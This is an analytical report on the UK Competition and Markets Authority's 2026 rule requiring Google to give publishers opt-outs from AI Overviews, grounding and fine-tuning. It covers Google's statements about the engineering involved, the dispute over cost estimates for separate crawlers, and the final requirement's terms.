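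The CMA weakened its own bargaining argument elsewhere in the consultation. It saw a low risk that opt-outs would make AI Overviews worse for readers, partly because Google's index is so large that it probably holds a substitute for whatever a publisher withdraws. If so, most publishers have little leverage on their own. The CMA also expected Google to strike deals with "key publishers" to keep their content. An opt-out therefore gives the most bargaining power to a publisher with material that nobody else has, and much less to the Leeds newspaper when forty other papers carry the same story.

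Tobitt (2026), in *Google ‘exploring updates’ to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews*, reported the first reactions, including Google's statement that it was already looking at such a control. Owen Meredith, chief executive of the News Media Association, which represents major UK news publishers, welcomed the opt-out but said that publishers would still struggle to get a fair price unless Google had a clear duty to negotiate. Meredith also urged the CMA to reconsider separate crawlers. Tim Cowen of the campaign group Movement for an Open Web said that opting out would only deprive publishers of the "meagre crumbs of traffic" they got from links in AI Overviews, and called for payment for the business they had lost.

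Cowen's objection is serious for publishers whose articles Google can easily replace, since they would give up those few clicks and the summary would still appear. It is weaker for a publisher with exclusive reporting, because Google might have no good source for the answer if that publisher opted out.

The CMA (2026) published three other proposals the same day: fair and transparent ranking of search results, screens on Android phones and in Chrome that ask people to choose a search engine, and a legal duty on Google to keep offering its tool for transferring search data to other services. It invited responses to all four until 25 February, so when Connal spoke to publishers on 11 February, the CMA had not yet decided whether to require the opt-out or how long Google would have to build it.

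## January to March 2026: what Google said about building an opt-out

Google answered the CMA on 28 January, the day the proposals came out, with a blog post by product manager Ron Eden, *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*. Eden wrote that the company was "exploring updates to our controls to let sites specifically opt out" of generative AI in Search. Eden presented this as the next step after robots.txt, limits on preview text and Google-Extended. Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google had given no timeline or details.

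Eden wrote that new controls had to avoid breaking Search in a way that gave people a "fragmented or confusing experience", and had to be "simple and scalable" for site owners. The only reason Eden gave for calling the subject complex was that changes could affect how people find information and how websites get found. The post did not mention any difficulty in building a control.

### Connal's speech to publishers

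Engineering came up two weeks later, at a London conference called News in the Digital Age. FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consultancy, hosted it with the Google News Initiative, Google's programme for supporting news organisations. More than 290 people from the news industry attended, according to FT Strategies' *News in the Digital Age 2026* (2026). Connal helped open the day and told publishers that a "generational shift in user behaviour" meant they could not carry on as before. In *New ways of doing news*, Clark found speakers and attendees fairly hopeful about AI, and thought this might be partly because a technology company and a newspaper organised the event together.

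Tobitt gave the fullest report of Connal's remarks on controls. Connal said Google had heard "pretty consistently" that publishers wanted more say over how their work appears in search, and that there was now a "set of proposals" from the UK authority. For the moment, Connal could tell publishers only that "we're exploring more granular controls". Connal said that "because AI is integral to how search works", putting the new controls in place was "a complex engineering, huge engineering project". Google had been "highly intentional" in its approach, Connal said, and was aiming for "simple, scalable tools that you can use to manage your content".

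Connal also accepted that publishers needed more information to make informed decisions about AI features, and said that "measuring users' engagement is key to that". Google said it had heard them "loud and clear". According to Clark, Connal described the company's conversations with publishers as "complex" and "not always easy".

Connal was saying that the work was large, not that Google could not do it. The talk of simple tools makes sense only if Google expected to build something. But Connal gave no date or cost, and did not explain which part of Search made the job so big. The only reason given in February for the amount of work was that AI was an essential part of Search. Google had used almost the same words in its guide for site owners, where it justified having no separate control at all by saying that AI was "integral" to Search.

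Connal also didn't say exactly which controls the "huge engineering project" included. Connal spoke of "the new controls" soon after mentioning the CMA's proposals, which covered whole sites, directories and single pages. A single switch for a whole site is presumably a smaller job than a setting for every page.

The consultation still had two weeks to run, and Google had an interest in stressing the difficulty because the CMA could still change its proposed six-month deadline. Connal manages Google's relations with publishers, not the engineering of Search. The remark is a good guide to Google's public position in February, but weak evidence of how much work the control needed.

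### How the remark got shorter

Tobitt's headline on 16 February was about licensing deals. The first sentence of the article described letting publishers opt out of AI Overviews "without affecting search" as the huge engineering project. Connal did not name AI Overviews in the remark itself, but Tobitt's reading is fair, since Connal had just referred to the UK proposals.

The next day, Search Engine Roundtable (2026) used the headline "Google: Allowing Opting Out Of AI Overviews Is A Huge Engineering Project". This left out the condition about ordinary search, which was what publishers cared about. A site could already leave AI Overviews by using nosnippet, but it would lose its preview text. The article itself quoted Connal at length.

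The claim changed again on social media. Connal had not said an opt-out was impossible, but PPC Land (2026) reports that Wicky Sri, who runs a startup, found it ironic that one should be "impossible" when AI could produce so much code.

### Preferred Sources, subscriptions and deals

Connal also described several things Google was doing for publishers and said many new features had come directly from conversations with them. One was Preferred Sources, which lets people choose outlets they want to see more often in Top Stories, the news box near the top of the results page. Google first tested it in June 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google brings Preferred Sources into AI Overviews and AI Mode today*. Google launched the feature in the United States that summer and offered it to English-language users worldwide in December.

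By then people had chosen nearly 90,000 sources, and someone who picked a source clicked through to it twice as often on average, according to Google's *Preferred Sources in Top Stories is now available in English* (2025). The feature may not have caused all those extra clicks, because people probably choose an outlet when they are already growing more interested in it. The feature also favours publishers that readers know by name. A regular reader of the Leeds newspaper might select it, but someone who looks up bus fares and finds the answer in an AI Overview has no reason to.

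Connal also mentioned a feature that highlights and prioritizes links to publications a user already subscribes to. Google had announced it two months earlier in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, for the Gemini app first and for AI Overviews and AI Mode later. The rollout to AI Overviews and AI Mode began in May 2026, according to Google's *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. Google extended Preferred Sources to both the same month. By then, people had selected more than 345,000 sources, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overviews Add Preferred Sources & New Carousel*.

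Connal said that Google's product teams had responded to publishers' worries about attribution by "putting more links on AIO", meaning AI Overviews. These changes may well bring some publishers more visitors, but none would let a publisher withdraw an article, and extra links in AI answers help only publishers whose work is still in them.

Finally, Connal offered money, saying Google was "testing different deals" and promising both a "slightly more scaled approach" and "more focused deals". Google had announced its first AI-related payments to news publishers in December. PPC Land reports that the pilot paid selected outlets and tested AI-written article summaries on their Google News pages, and that Der Spiegel, El País and The Washington Post were among the first to join.

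Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, closed the conference by announcing that his newspaper had signed as well. Google would license its journalism for "a series of AI pilot projects". Slade praised the company for "showing up to the debate" after "a long road" to an agreement, but said, "We don't yet know precisely where this will take us." FT Strategies' *Human judgement becomes the differentiating factor* excerpts the speech, in which Slade also warned against AI systems that treat journalism as raw material to be "scraped, summarised, and recombined without responsibility".

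The Financial Times had complained to the House of Lords committee in 2024 about Google's use of its work in AI answers, and it still had an interest in an opt-out after the deal. In its response to the CMA's consultation, it asked for separate controls over grounding, training and fine-tuning, "at both directory and page level", according to Cross-Kovoor (2026), in *Google Agrees to Give Publishers an AI Overview Opt-Out, but Concerns Remain*. It argued that bundled or imprecise controls would weaken its ability to negotiate. A publisher with a licence still has to renew it, and will get better terms if it can credibly threaten to leave. Most publishers had no licence, so a general control mattered more to them than the deal Slade had signed.

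### From "exploring" to "developing"

On 18 March the CMA published the responses to its consultation, and Google published a second blog post. Much of the post was about search rankings and choice screens. In a short passage on publishers, Google (2026) wrote, "We are developing further updates to our controls". As in January, the aim was to let sites opt out specifically of generative AI features in Search. The table compares the three public statements.

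| | Post of 28 January | Speech of 11 February | Post of 18 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the work | "Exploring updates" | "Exploring more granular controls" | "Developing further updates" |
| Difficulty | Possible effects on users and websites | A "huge engineering project" | Not mentioned |
| Design | Simple, scalable and not disruptive to Search | Simple and scalable | Not mentioned |
| Engagement data for publishers | Not mentioned | Connal accepted the need | Not mentioned |
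| Launch date, cost or technical detail | None | None | None |

Between January and February, Google added the engineering explanation but still said it was only "exploring" an opt-out. By March it said it was "developing" one and no longer mentioned the engineering. "Developing" means work has started, whereas "exploring" leaves open whether to build anything, but Google had still not promised a release. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google "Developing" Opt-Out of Generative AI Features in Search* (2026) reported the new verb the same day and called it big news for site owners. Google did not say when development began, so the wording doesn't show whether engineers were already at work when Connal spoke.

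Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), its formal submission to the CMA, gives an earlier and clearer sign of its position. Google dated the 58-page document 25 February, two weeks after the speech, but the public could not read it until 18 March. Google objected to much of what the CMA wanted, but wrote that it had reviewed the proposed grounding control for Search and the plan to clarify Google-Extended, and "considers them achievable". It added that recent discussions with publishers had persuaded it that both could be useful to them.

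Google did not contradict Connal, since a project can be both huge and achievable. But this was the obvious place to cite the size of the job as an argument against the basic control, and Google accepted the control without doing so. It raised engineering objections only to other ideas, including separate crawlers and splitting Google-Extended into one control for training and another for grounding.

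Google also opposed page-level opt-outs. It said that repeatedly crawling pages as publishers switched them in and out would raise costs for both sides and could produce a "fragmented and inconsistent user experience". Eden had used similar language in January. The "simple, scalable tools" that Connal promised would therefore probably apply to whole sites. They would be "more granular" than the existing controls because they separated AI features from ordinary results, but a newspaper could not use them to withhold a single investigation from AI features.

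The submission also makes Connal's remarks about data look more limited. Google opposed a new measure of click quality, arguing that publishers could judge their visitors from their own analytics and Search Console. It also rejected separate figures for each search feature, which the CMA had provisionally decided not to require, but offered to keep working with the CMA on "actionable, proportionate metrics" for AI features. This position is compatible with hearing publishers "loud and clear", but it would have given them less than some had asked for.

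Google used the opt-out to argue against further rules on attribution. Publishers could leave if it credited them badly, it said, so it already had every reason to credit them well. This argument is weak for the many publishers whose articles Google could easily replace.

Google also did not accept that publishers needed protecting. It disputed the CMA's finding that Google supplied 37% of referrals to news publishers, citing research by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Ofcom had found that online intermediaries, which include search engines and social media, accounted for 29% of the time people spend on news. The CMA, however, was counting how visitors reach publishers' websites. Someone who watches an hour of television news and then opens one article through Google adds at least an hour to Ofcom's total but only one visit to the CMA's. Google put its more detailed criticism of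 the 37% figure in a confidential annex.

Reuters' *Google developing options to allow AI opt-out in search* (2026) reported the promised control and Google's warning of "disproportionate and detrimental consequences" for users and publishers. Google was warning about parts of the full package of proposals, which also covered rankings and choice screens, not about the basic opt-out. Reuters also quoted the News Media Association, which wanted assurance that publishers who opted out would not lose prominence in ordinary search through "knock-on effects".

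Cross-Kovoor's headline the next day was that Google had agreed to give publishers an opt-out. That was nearly right for a control covering whole sites, though Google had not yet said when the control would arrive. Publishers had asked for considerably more. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, wanted the CMA to treat all publishers as opted out unless they chose to join. Under the control Google was developing, articles could appear in AI Overviews until their publisher opted the site out.

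## February to June 2026: the dispute over how much engineering an opt-out needs

Google had made the same case to the CMA before Connal told publishers about a "huge engineering project". It told the regulator that a new control over AI features in Search would involve "massive complexity", partly because engineers would have to connect it directly to the systems that crawl pages, index them and serve results. The CMA's consultation paper of 28 January quotes the phrase and also records Google's view that a control over grounding was technically feasible.

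Google and the publishers then argued about four pieces of work: keeping content out of AI answers, letting publishers do this page by page, keeping content out of fine-tuning, and using separate crawlers for search and AI. These differ greatly in difficulty. Google changed its position on page-level control and fine-tuning before the CMA's final decision in June.

### Leaving a page out of an AI answer

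An opt-out from grounding has to stop Google from using a page in AI answers while still allowing it in search results. Noindex is simpler because it removes the page from the index, which ends both uses. With an opt-out, the page stays in the index with a marker, and Google's systems have to check that marker when they choose sources for an AI answer.

The table below is a simplified illustration, not Google's actual design. In it, Google's index holds one record for each page, with a field for whether the publisher allows the page to be used in AI answers. The Leeds newspaper has set the field to "no" for its article on bus fares. A reader asks why fares are going up, and the ranking systems return five pages.

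| Rank | Page | AI answers allowed? | Ordinary results | Source for the AI Overview? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City council's transport page | Yes | Link and preview | Yes |
| 2 | Leeds newspaper's article | No | Link and preview | No |
| 3 | Bus company's notice | Yes | Link and preview | Yes |
| 4 | Broadcaster's report | Yes | Link and preview | Yes |
| 5 | Passengers' forum | Yes | Link and preview | Not needed |

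If the model uses three sources, it receives the pages ranked first, third and fourth. The newspaper's article stays second in the ordinary results and keeps its preview. Under noindex, the article would have no record, so the ranking systems would not find it and each page below it would move up a place.

In this example, the opt-out is a single check between ranking and writing, but real search is more complicated. Google has not published a breakdown of the work, though its descriptions of Search suggest what some of it might involve. A model that runs several related searches has to apply the check to each one. And because Google groups near-identical pages, engineers have to decide whether an opt-out on the Leeds newspaper's copy of an agency story covers the whole group or only that copy.

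Guardian Media Group's *GMG response* to the CMA describes AI systems that save search material, perhaps once a day, and reuse it in many answers. If Google does this, an opt-out would also have to cover the saved copies, which could complicate the engineering.

Still, Google already had nosnippet to build on. The new control had to do what nosnippet did without removing the preview, and it had to let a publisher opt out a whole site easily. The CMA expected the control to "largely work within Google's existing system architecture", which is persuasive for grounding, given the nosnippet precedent.

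Limiting the control to UK readers should not have added much engineering work either. Google already identifies where its users are, and the CMA found no evidence that Google would need a second model for British searches.

Guardian Media Group thought three months was enough time to introduce the publisher controls, because Google already had Google-Extended and would not have to build from scratch. Nosnippet is the better precedent, since Google-Extended does not affect AI answers in Search. An existing filter shows that a new one is possible, but it is little help in estimating how long Google needs to test the new one across billions of searches.

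The CMA redacted two facts that would help to settle the dispute: how long Google took to launch Google-Extended, then an entirely new control, and how soon Google thought the new search control could go live. The CMA cited Bindra's April 2024 slides as evidence that Google had been evaluating finer controls for almost two years, but it redacted what Google's later internal documents showed.

### A choice for every page

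In February Google argued that page-level control would mean constantly re-crawling pages as publishers changed their minds. Whether that is true depends on where the publisher records its choice.

If the choice is in the page's code, Google learns of a change only when Googlebot next fetches the page. If the Leeds newspaper took an article out of AI answers in the morning and put it back in the evening, Google would need two extra fetches to keep up, and the extra work could add up if thousands of publishers did the same. But Google's existing tags already work this way, and Google does not promise to fetch a page as soon as its tag changes.

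The publisher could also record its choice with Google instead of on its own site. Google already lets site owners temporarily block a page from search results through Search Console, and the CMA understood that this works faster than waiting for a re-crawl. If Google kept a similar list of addresses to exclude from AI answers, a publisher could change the list without Googlebot visiting the page.

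Guardian Media Group preferred a tag. It pointed out that Google already reads several instructions from individual pages, including noindex and nosnippet, and accepts similar instructions from a web server for images, videos and PDF files. It argued that a similar tag for AI would be "technically feasible" and that complaints about the difficulty of using robots.txt did not account for the other options. The News Media Association was less specific, saying that Google's page-level controls in other contexts made it reasonable to assume that comparable solutions were achievable for AI.

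Robots.txt works best for whole directories. A newspaper can block its sports section with one line, but it might need 3,000 lines to block 3,000 scattered articles. The CMA accepted in January that page-level control could cost more because it would depart from the robots.txt standard. It inferred from nosnippet, which already works page by page, that the cost was manageable and probably lower than the benefits. In its final decision, it added that it had not seen evidence that page-level control would require more crawling.

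Google then told the CMA that page-level control was feasible but would take nine months. It gave "additional engineering work" as one reason, and the CMA redacted the rest of the explanation. By contrast, Google intended to release the main parts of its new control within six months and expected to launch some of them in June.

The nine months are the best public sign that part of the project was substantial, but they are a rough guide at most. Such a period includes design, testing and waiting as well as engineering, and a company about to receive a binding deadline has good reason to ask for plenty of time.

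Google also worried about having to do the work twice. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on how websites should express their preferences about AI. Google said that both it and publishers would suffer if the industry settled on a different method after Google had built its own. This is a reasonable concern, and the CMA said it would consider changing the rule if a new standard emerged.

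Even after accepting page-level control, Google opposed any duty to make it fast-acting, automatable or compatible with other companies' systems. It said such a duty would be disproportionate and would not make the control more effective. If an AI Overview misreported a newspaper's investigation, an opt-out that took three weeks to work would come after most of the damage. The CMA required the controls to be "effective and efficient", which left open how quickly they had to work.

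DMG Media's *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google's general search services* also asked for separate choices over AI Overviews and AI Mode. It said this "should not be difficult from a technical standpoint", because Microsoft already gives publishers reports on how their content performs in AI answers. That is weak evidence, since counting how often a feature uses a page is a different task from keeping the page out of it. Google said AI Overviews and AI Mode were increasingly working as one. The CMA did not require separate choices, partly because they might be more onerous for Google and partly because too many settings could confuse publishers.

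### What a model has already learned

Google objected more strongly to an opt-out from fine-tuning. In its February response, it listed training and fine-tuning controls for AI features in Search among the "unworkable alternatives" that it said the CMA had rightly left out. Its main technical reason, which it had given before the consultation, was that Search also uses fine-tuned models to rank pages, so an opt-out could make rankings less accurate unless Google maintained duplicate models.

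The harm to any single article's ranking is probably small, because Google ranks new articles every day that no model has been trained on. The risk is greater if many similar publishers withdraw together. A model fine-tuned without local journalism, for example, might become worse at distinguishing good local reports from poor ones.

Publishers doubted that Google needed duplicate models. The News Media Association argued that ranking systems find and order pages while generative systems compose new text, and that Google's architecture treats the two differently. Guardian Media Group noted that, according to the CMA's summary, Google had described trying to "maintain the hard distinction" between generative and ranking models. It took "maintain" to mean that the models were already separate, so merging them would be a choice.

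One verb in a regulator's paraphrase is weak evidence for that conclusion. The News Media Association correctly distinguishes two tasks, but a company can use one model for both, or derive two models from a common one. Neither publisher group could see inside Google's systems, as the association itself complained.

DMG Media was more concerned that Google might use fine-tuning to get round an opt-out from grounding. Unlike grounding, fine-tuning permanently changes the model. DMG Media argued that if Google fine-tuned its models often enough on new articles, it could rely less on retrieving them. Google replied that a model working only from its training would be static, often out of date and prone to hallucination. Google was surely right in 2026 about news such as the previous night's council vote, but a model could use what it had learned from a guide to pruning roses, which changes little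 from year to year, without retrieving the page.

Everyone accepted that little could be done about content a model had already been trained on. During fine-tuning, each example slightly changes many of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and later examples change the same numbers again. In a much simplified case, suppose a parameter starts at 0.50. The Leeds article raises it to 0.52, and a recipe then lowers it to 0.49. Google cannot remove the article's effect by subtracting 0.02, because the recipe would have changed the parameter by a different amount if it had not already been at 0.52. With billions of parameters and millions of examples, the reliable way to remove one article is to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat the fine-tuning without it.

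Leaving an article out of the next round of fine-tuning is much easier, since Google only has to drop it from the data beforehand. The CMA's final rule covers this exclusion but does not require Google to remove what its models have already learned.

Google largely dropped its objection on those terms. It told the CMA that, when fine-tuning models used only to write responses in Search's AI features, it could avoid adding back content that publishers had withheld through Google-Extended. It also said it did not expect to need an additional control.

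The word "exclusively" implies that Google can tell at least some generative models apart from the ones it uses for ranking, which supports the publishers more than Guardian Media Group's reading of "maintain" did. But it also makes the concession narrower than it first appears, because models used for both generation and ranking are not covered. Google had not agreed to duplicate its shared models, and the CMA had not asked it to delete anything, so the work Google accepted was smaller than the work it had called unworkable.

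The CMA judged that the extra cost would be "modest". Google-Extended already covered training, so Google could extend an existing system, and it could share some of the engineering with the grounding control. The CMA did not expect a significant loss of quality, because Google's index is so large and Google could pay for content it particularly needed. The CMA redacted a further reason for expecting the wider costs to be modest, along with a phrase describing which of Google's models the rule would affect. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the CMA dealt with the models that Google uses for both ranking and writing.

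### Splitting Googlebot

The most ambitious proposal was to separate Google's crawlers, so that publishers could choose which uses to allow before Google copied a page. In one version that the CMA considered, Google would run one crawler for search indexing, another for training and fine-tuning, and a third for grounding. The Leeds newspaper could allow the search crawler and block the other two. It could do this with robots.txt, which works only if the crawler obeys it, or with a firewall, which blocks the crawler's requests either way.

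Palmieri and Hufnagel argued for this in *Google's AI advantage*, a post on the blog of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. They objected that under the CMA's plan Google would design the opt-out, run it and decide what it covered, and that publishers would have little way of knowing whether Google respected their choices.

They supported the case with data from Cloudflare's network. Over two months, Googlebot reached about 1.8 times as many different pages as OpenAI's GPTBot and 3.3 times as many as Microsoft's Bingbot. Among customers of Cloudflare's blocking tool, nearly seven times as many sites blocked other popular AI crawlers as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. The figures are good evidence that publishers feel unable to refuse Googlebot, but they don't show how hard splitting it would be. Cloudflare had a commercial interest, since it sells tools for blocking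 AI crawlers and has proposed a system for charging them.

DMG Media made the best practical argument for separate crawlers. When Googlebot visits a site, the publisher's records show the visit but not what Google will do with the copy. With separate crawlers, the records would show the purpose and time of each visit. Publishers could use this information to negotiate prices and to spot some breaches of the rules without waiting for the CMA.

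DMG Media went too far, however, in claiming that Google could not recombine the data because it would never have collected opted-out content for AI. Google's search crawler would still have collected the same article for the ordinary results, and Google could pass that copy to its AI systems, so someone would have to check that it didn't. The CMA made the same point and concluded that separate crawlers and better controls were "comparably effective". It accepted that separation might give publishers more data but did not think they needed it to make a meaningful choice.

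Other trade bodies differed on how soon to use the remedy. The News/Media Alliance recommended splitting Googlebot instead of relying only on controls that Google designed. The News Media Association wanted the CMA to be ready to order separation if Google failed to comply, and the European Publishers Council asked for a credible route to structural remedies if the controls proved insufficient. Microsoft told the CMA that separation would be disproportionate, but it had its own reason to object because Bingbot also collects pages for both search and AI.

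Google objected mainly to the cost. AI Overviews draw on the ordinary search index, so pages collected by a separate AI crawler would have to be stored elsewhere. Google said it would need a second index, new systems for moving data into it, rules about which products could read it and a schedule for re-crawling. It would then have to pay for the crawling, computing and storage every year. Google estimated the direct cost at more than £150 million a year, averaged over five years. The CMA published only that lower limit, and Google described its estimates as "directional only".

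The table shows the main cost figures in the consultation paper.

| Work or effect | Published figure | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate crawlers: Google's direct costs | Over £150 million a year | Google |
| Separate crawlers: retraining models on the new data | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Google |
| Separate crawlers: costs to publishers, web hosts and delivery networks | Hundreds of millions a year | Google |
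| Separate crawlers: other companies' data transfer | At least £25 million to £50 million a year | CMA |
| Separate crawlers: Google's extra electricity | £30 million to £45 million a year | CMA |
| Data and attribution duties in the draft rule | Up to £3.5 million a year | Google |
| New control over AI features in Search | No separate figure, but less than separate crawlers | Google |

DMG Media compared the £150 million for separate crawlers with £3.5 million for the CMA's proposed rule. The comparison is wrong because the smaller figure covers only the data and attribution duties, not the control itself. The consultation paper gives no separate figure for the control and says only that it would cost significantly less than separate crawlers.

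Publishers also argued that another crawler would be little burden because Google already ran so many. DMG Media counted at least 24, though eight of those were fetchers that visit a page only when a user triggers them. The CMA replied that the crawlers' size mattered, not their number. According to figures it cited for May 2025, Googlebot made about half of all web crawls, Google's image crawler made 3.3%, and its other crawlers made 4.3% combined. An AI crawler covering the whole web would be much closer in size to Googlebot than to Google's smaller crawlers.

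As well as using Google's numbers, the CMA estimated the cost to websites using OpenAI's crawlers as a guide, because in July 2025 they were about 30% as active as Googlebot. It assumed that a separate AI crawler would fetch the equivalent of 30% of Google's 100-million-gigabyte index each month. At 12 cents a gigabyte, those 30 million gigabytes a month would cost about $43 million a year. Converting this to pounds, discounting later years and assuming no cost in the first year brings the average to around £25 million. Doubling the amount of data gives the upper figure of £50 million.

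Guardian Media Group and DMG Media said that another crawler would make little difference to their own costs. That is compatible with the CMA's estimate, because a few pounds per site add up across an index of hundreds of billions of pages. DMG Media made a better point, that total crawling might fall if many publishers blocked the AI crawler. The CMA's use of OpenAI as a guide partly allows for this, since many sites already block OpenAI's crawlers, but nobody knows how many would block Google's.

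The electricity estimate is less reliable. The CMA started from the emissions of Common Crawl, a non-profit that makes copies of web pages available to researchers and companies. It then scaled the figure up to account for Googlebot's much larger share of crawling and for the images and code it also fetches. The CMA called this method "highly illustrative". The estimate can suggest a cost in the tens of millions of pounds, but it rests on too many assumptions to confirm Google's £150 million.

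Guardian Media Group's most interesting objection was that Google had estimated the work for the wrong thing. It said publishers wanted separate controls over each use of their work, which Google could provide without duplicating its infrastructure. That may well be true, but fetching a page once and applying different permissions to the copy, as Google already does with Google-Extended, doesn't require a separate crawler. The objection therefore weakens both Google's estimate of the engineering needed and the argument that publishers needed the crawlers split.

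The CMA still held that separation would cost materially more. It published no cost for the control, but its conclusion is reasonable because a control adds a check to systems that Google already runs, while a full AI crawler repeats much of their work. Guardian Media Group's remaining complaint was about fairness. It said £150 million was small compared with Google's annual revenue of more than $346 billion, and that the CMA had ignored what a less effective remedy might cost publishers. The CMA could disregard Google's revenue because it had found the two remedies comparably effective, and the law then required it to choose the less onerous one. Publishers who do not trust Google to apply its own controls will reject that finding and therefore the rest of the CMA's reasoning.

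### "Unlikely to be high"

In its final decision, the CMA concluded that the burden of implementing the required controls was "unlikely to be high". It based this on Google's announcement on 18 March that it was developing an opt-out from AI features in Search.

By itself, the inference is weak. A company may start a large engineering project because it expects to be ordered to. Google's announcement showed that the work was possible and that Google was willing to begin, but not that it would take little engineering. The nosnippet precedent and Google's acceptance of the grounding control better support the CMA's conclusion.

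The conclusion also conflicts with Connal's remark less than it seems. Connal was describing the size of a project, while the CMA was judging whether the burden on Google was proportionate, by comparing it with the expected benefits and with the cost of separate crawlers. A change that affects crawling, indexing and serving could occupy many engineers for months and still be a light burden for a company as large as Google. Even £150 million a year, the lower limit published for separate crawlers, is about 0.06% of the annual revenue that Guardian Media Group cited for Google, and the CMA expected the control to cost significantly less.

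The two would conflict only if Connal had meant that the work was too large for the CMA to require, which Connal did not say. Nothing public confirms that the project was "huge", because the CMA redacted Google's estimate of the launch time and the consultation paper gives no separate cost for the control. The description fits page-level control best, since Google asked for nine months to build it. But in February Google was still arguing that it should not have to build page-level control.

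## June 2026: the binding UK requirement

On 3 June 2026, the CMA decided against Google on page-level control and imposed the Publisher Conduct Requirement. It was the first conduct requirement the CMA had imposed on any company, and the CMA called the opt-out a "world first". The rule also covers AI training, the information Google must give publishers and how it credits them. It runs until 10 October 2030, when Google's designation is due to end, unless the CMA changes or revokes it sooner.

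### What Google has to do

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* mainly requires Google to give publishers "effective controls" over their Search Content, meaning anything Google collects from their sites while crawling the web for its search engine. Publishers must be able to withhold it from training and from grounding, both inside Search and in products such as the Gemini app.

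The CMA expects Google to do this with two settings, according to its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*. A new control governs grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google-Extended governs the rest: grounding in Gemini, training Gemini's models and, newly, fine-tuning the models that write AI answers in Search. The Leeds newspaper cannot refuse fine-tuning for AI Overviews and still let Gemini base answers on the same articles, because Google-Extended controls both. Only the new control has to work for directories and single pages.

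Google also has to extend the controls to new AI products while it is developing them. If it waited until a product's release, the product's model could already have been trained on articles that publishers meant to withhold. The requirement keeps the draft's ban on obtaining opted-out content elsewhere. But the CMA's example now describes Google "knowingly" paying another company to crawl a site, which gives Google a defence if it buys data without realising it contains opted-out articles.

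Google must publish clear explanations of how it uses Search Content for training and grounding, and of what each control does and does not cover. It may leave out commercial information if disclosure might significantly harm its legitimate interests, but it must tell the CMA what it left out and why. It may not withhold information solely because publishers might opt out if they knew it.

Like the draft, the final rule requires Google to give publishers separate engagement figures for AI features. The CMA also wants Google to label visits that come from AI features. The Leeds newspaper could then use its own analytics to see how long those visitors stay and how many subscribe, and so check whether AI Overviews send the "higher-quality clicks" that Liz Reid described in 2025. The CMA preferred labels to a quality score calculated by Google because publishers would trust their own measurements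 more.

Finally, Google must still take "reasonable steps" to credit sources in AI features, though the CMA reworded this duty.

### What changed after January

The table compares the January draft with the final rule and its notes.

| Subject | January draft | June rule | CMA's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models for AI features in Search | No control | Control over training, including fine-tuning | Stronger bargaining position for publishers, and less scope for Google to get round an opt-out |
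| Directory and page-level opt-outs | In the notes | In the binding text | Benefits that a whole-site control could not provide |
| Attribution | "Sufficient" | Clear and accurate, with a clear way to reach the source | "Sufficient" was ambiguous |
| Figures on factual accuracy | Expected | Not expected | Possible disadvantage to Google against rivals |
| Retaliation outside the UK | No specific clause | Banned | Publishers might fear demotion abroad |
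| Independent audit at the start | Planned | Dropped | Google's own plan and reports should be enough |

Page-level control is in the binding text and not only in the notes, so Google can't argue that a switch for whole sites is enough. Putting it there also let the CMA set a separate deadline for it.

The attribution duty now specifies more precisely what readers should see, but it is less clear about which sources Google has to credit. Under the January notes, Google was expected to link to any page that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that such contributions were hard to identify and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA accepted that the phrase was ambiguous and technically difficult to apply, and removed it without setting another threshold. The text therefore doesn't establish whether Google complies if an AI Overview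 draws on five articles but links to only three.

The CMA had also wanted Google to publish measurements of how accurate its AI answers were. It dropped this because readers and publishers could not compare Google's figures with those of rivals that published none, and because it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. Google still has to explain how it checks and measures accuracy, but does not have to publish the results. The CMA's argument is reasonable as a matter of competition, but a publisher deciding whether to leave AI Overviews would still want to know how often they are wrong.

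Dropping the independent audit was probably the most useful change for Google. Several publishers and trade bodies had supported the audit, while Google called it inefficient and disproportionate. Google will now report on its own tests, and the CMA can commission an outside expert if it has concerns. This gives little reassurance to publishers who already doubted that Google would apply its controls honestly.

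The ban on retaliation became narrower in one respect, but it now also applies outside the UK, so Google may not rank the Leeds newspaper lower in its American results to punish it for opting out in the UK.

The draft barred Google from displaying opted-out pages differently in ordinary search, whatever its reason. The June text instead forbids Google to "penalise" publishers, and the notes refer to adverse changes whose "purpose" is to treat opted-out pages differently. A publisher whose listing looks worse after it opts out may therefore have to argue about Google's motives. It would still have a strong case if its snippets disappeared, since the notes say opting out should not cause this.

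### Answers shown in the UK

The rule applies when the reader is in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. If someone in Leeds asks Google how to make cassoulet, a French cookery site has the same right to stay out of the AI Overview as a British one. If someone in Chicago asks about bus fares in Leeds, the rule does not stop Google from basing its answer on the Leeds newspaper's article, even if the newspaper has opted out. Google can rely on the location a device reports, so an American visiting Leeds counts as a UK reader.

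Google had pointed out that the January draft could cover a foreign publisher's content even in answers shown outside the UK. In response, the CMA limited the duties on controls, information and attribution to answers shown in the UK. It kept foreign publishers in the rule so that all sites competing for UK readers would have the same choices.

This limit matters most to publishers with many readers abroad. The CMA noted that the Guardian earned 38% of its revenue overseas and that the Independent earned about a quarter of its revenue in the United States. It used these figures to argue that most of UK publishers' revenue comes from UK readers. The two newspapers' foreign revenue is nonetheless outside the rule's reach, although not all of it depends on search.

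A publisher's opt-out from training is harder to confine to one country, because the same model can generate answers in the UK and the US. Google could either respect the opt-out everywhere or keep a separate model for the UK. Respecting it everywhere seems more likely, since Google-Extended already works worldwide. The CMA left Google free to apply the rest of the rule outside the UK too.

### What publishers asked for and did not get

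Some publishers wanted Google to ask permission before using their work in AI. They argued that they had let Google crawl their sites to list and link to their pages, and that using those pages to write answers went beyond this. The CMA replied that its rule dealt with Google's power in search, was separate from the government's unfinished work on AI and copyright, and would be effective without an opt-in.

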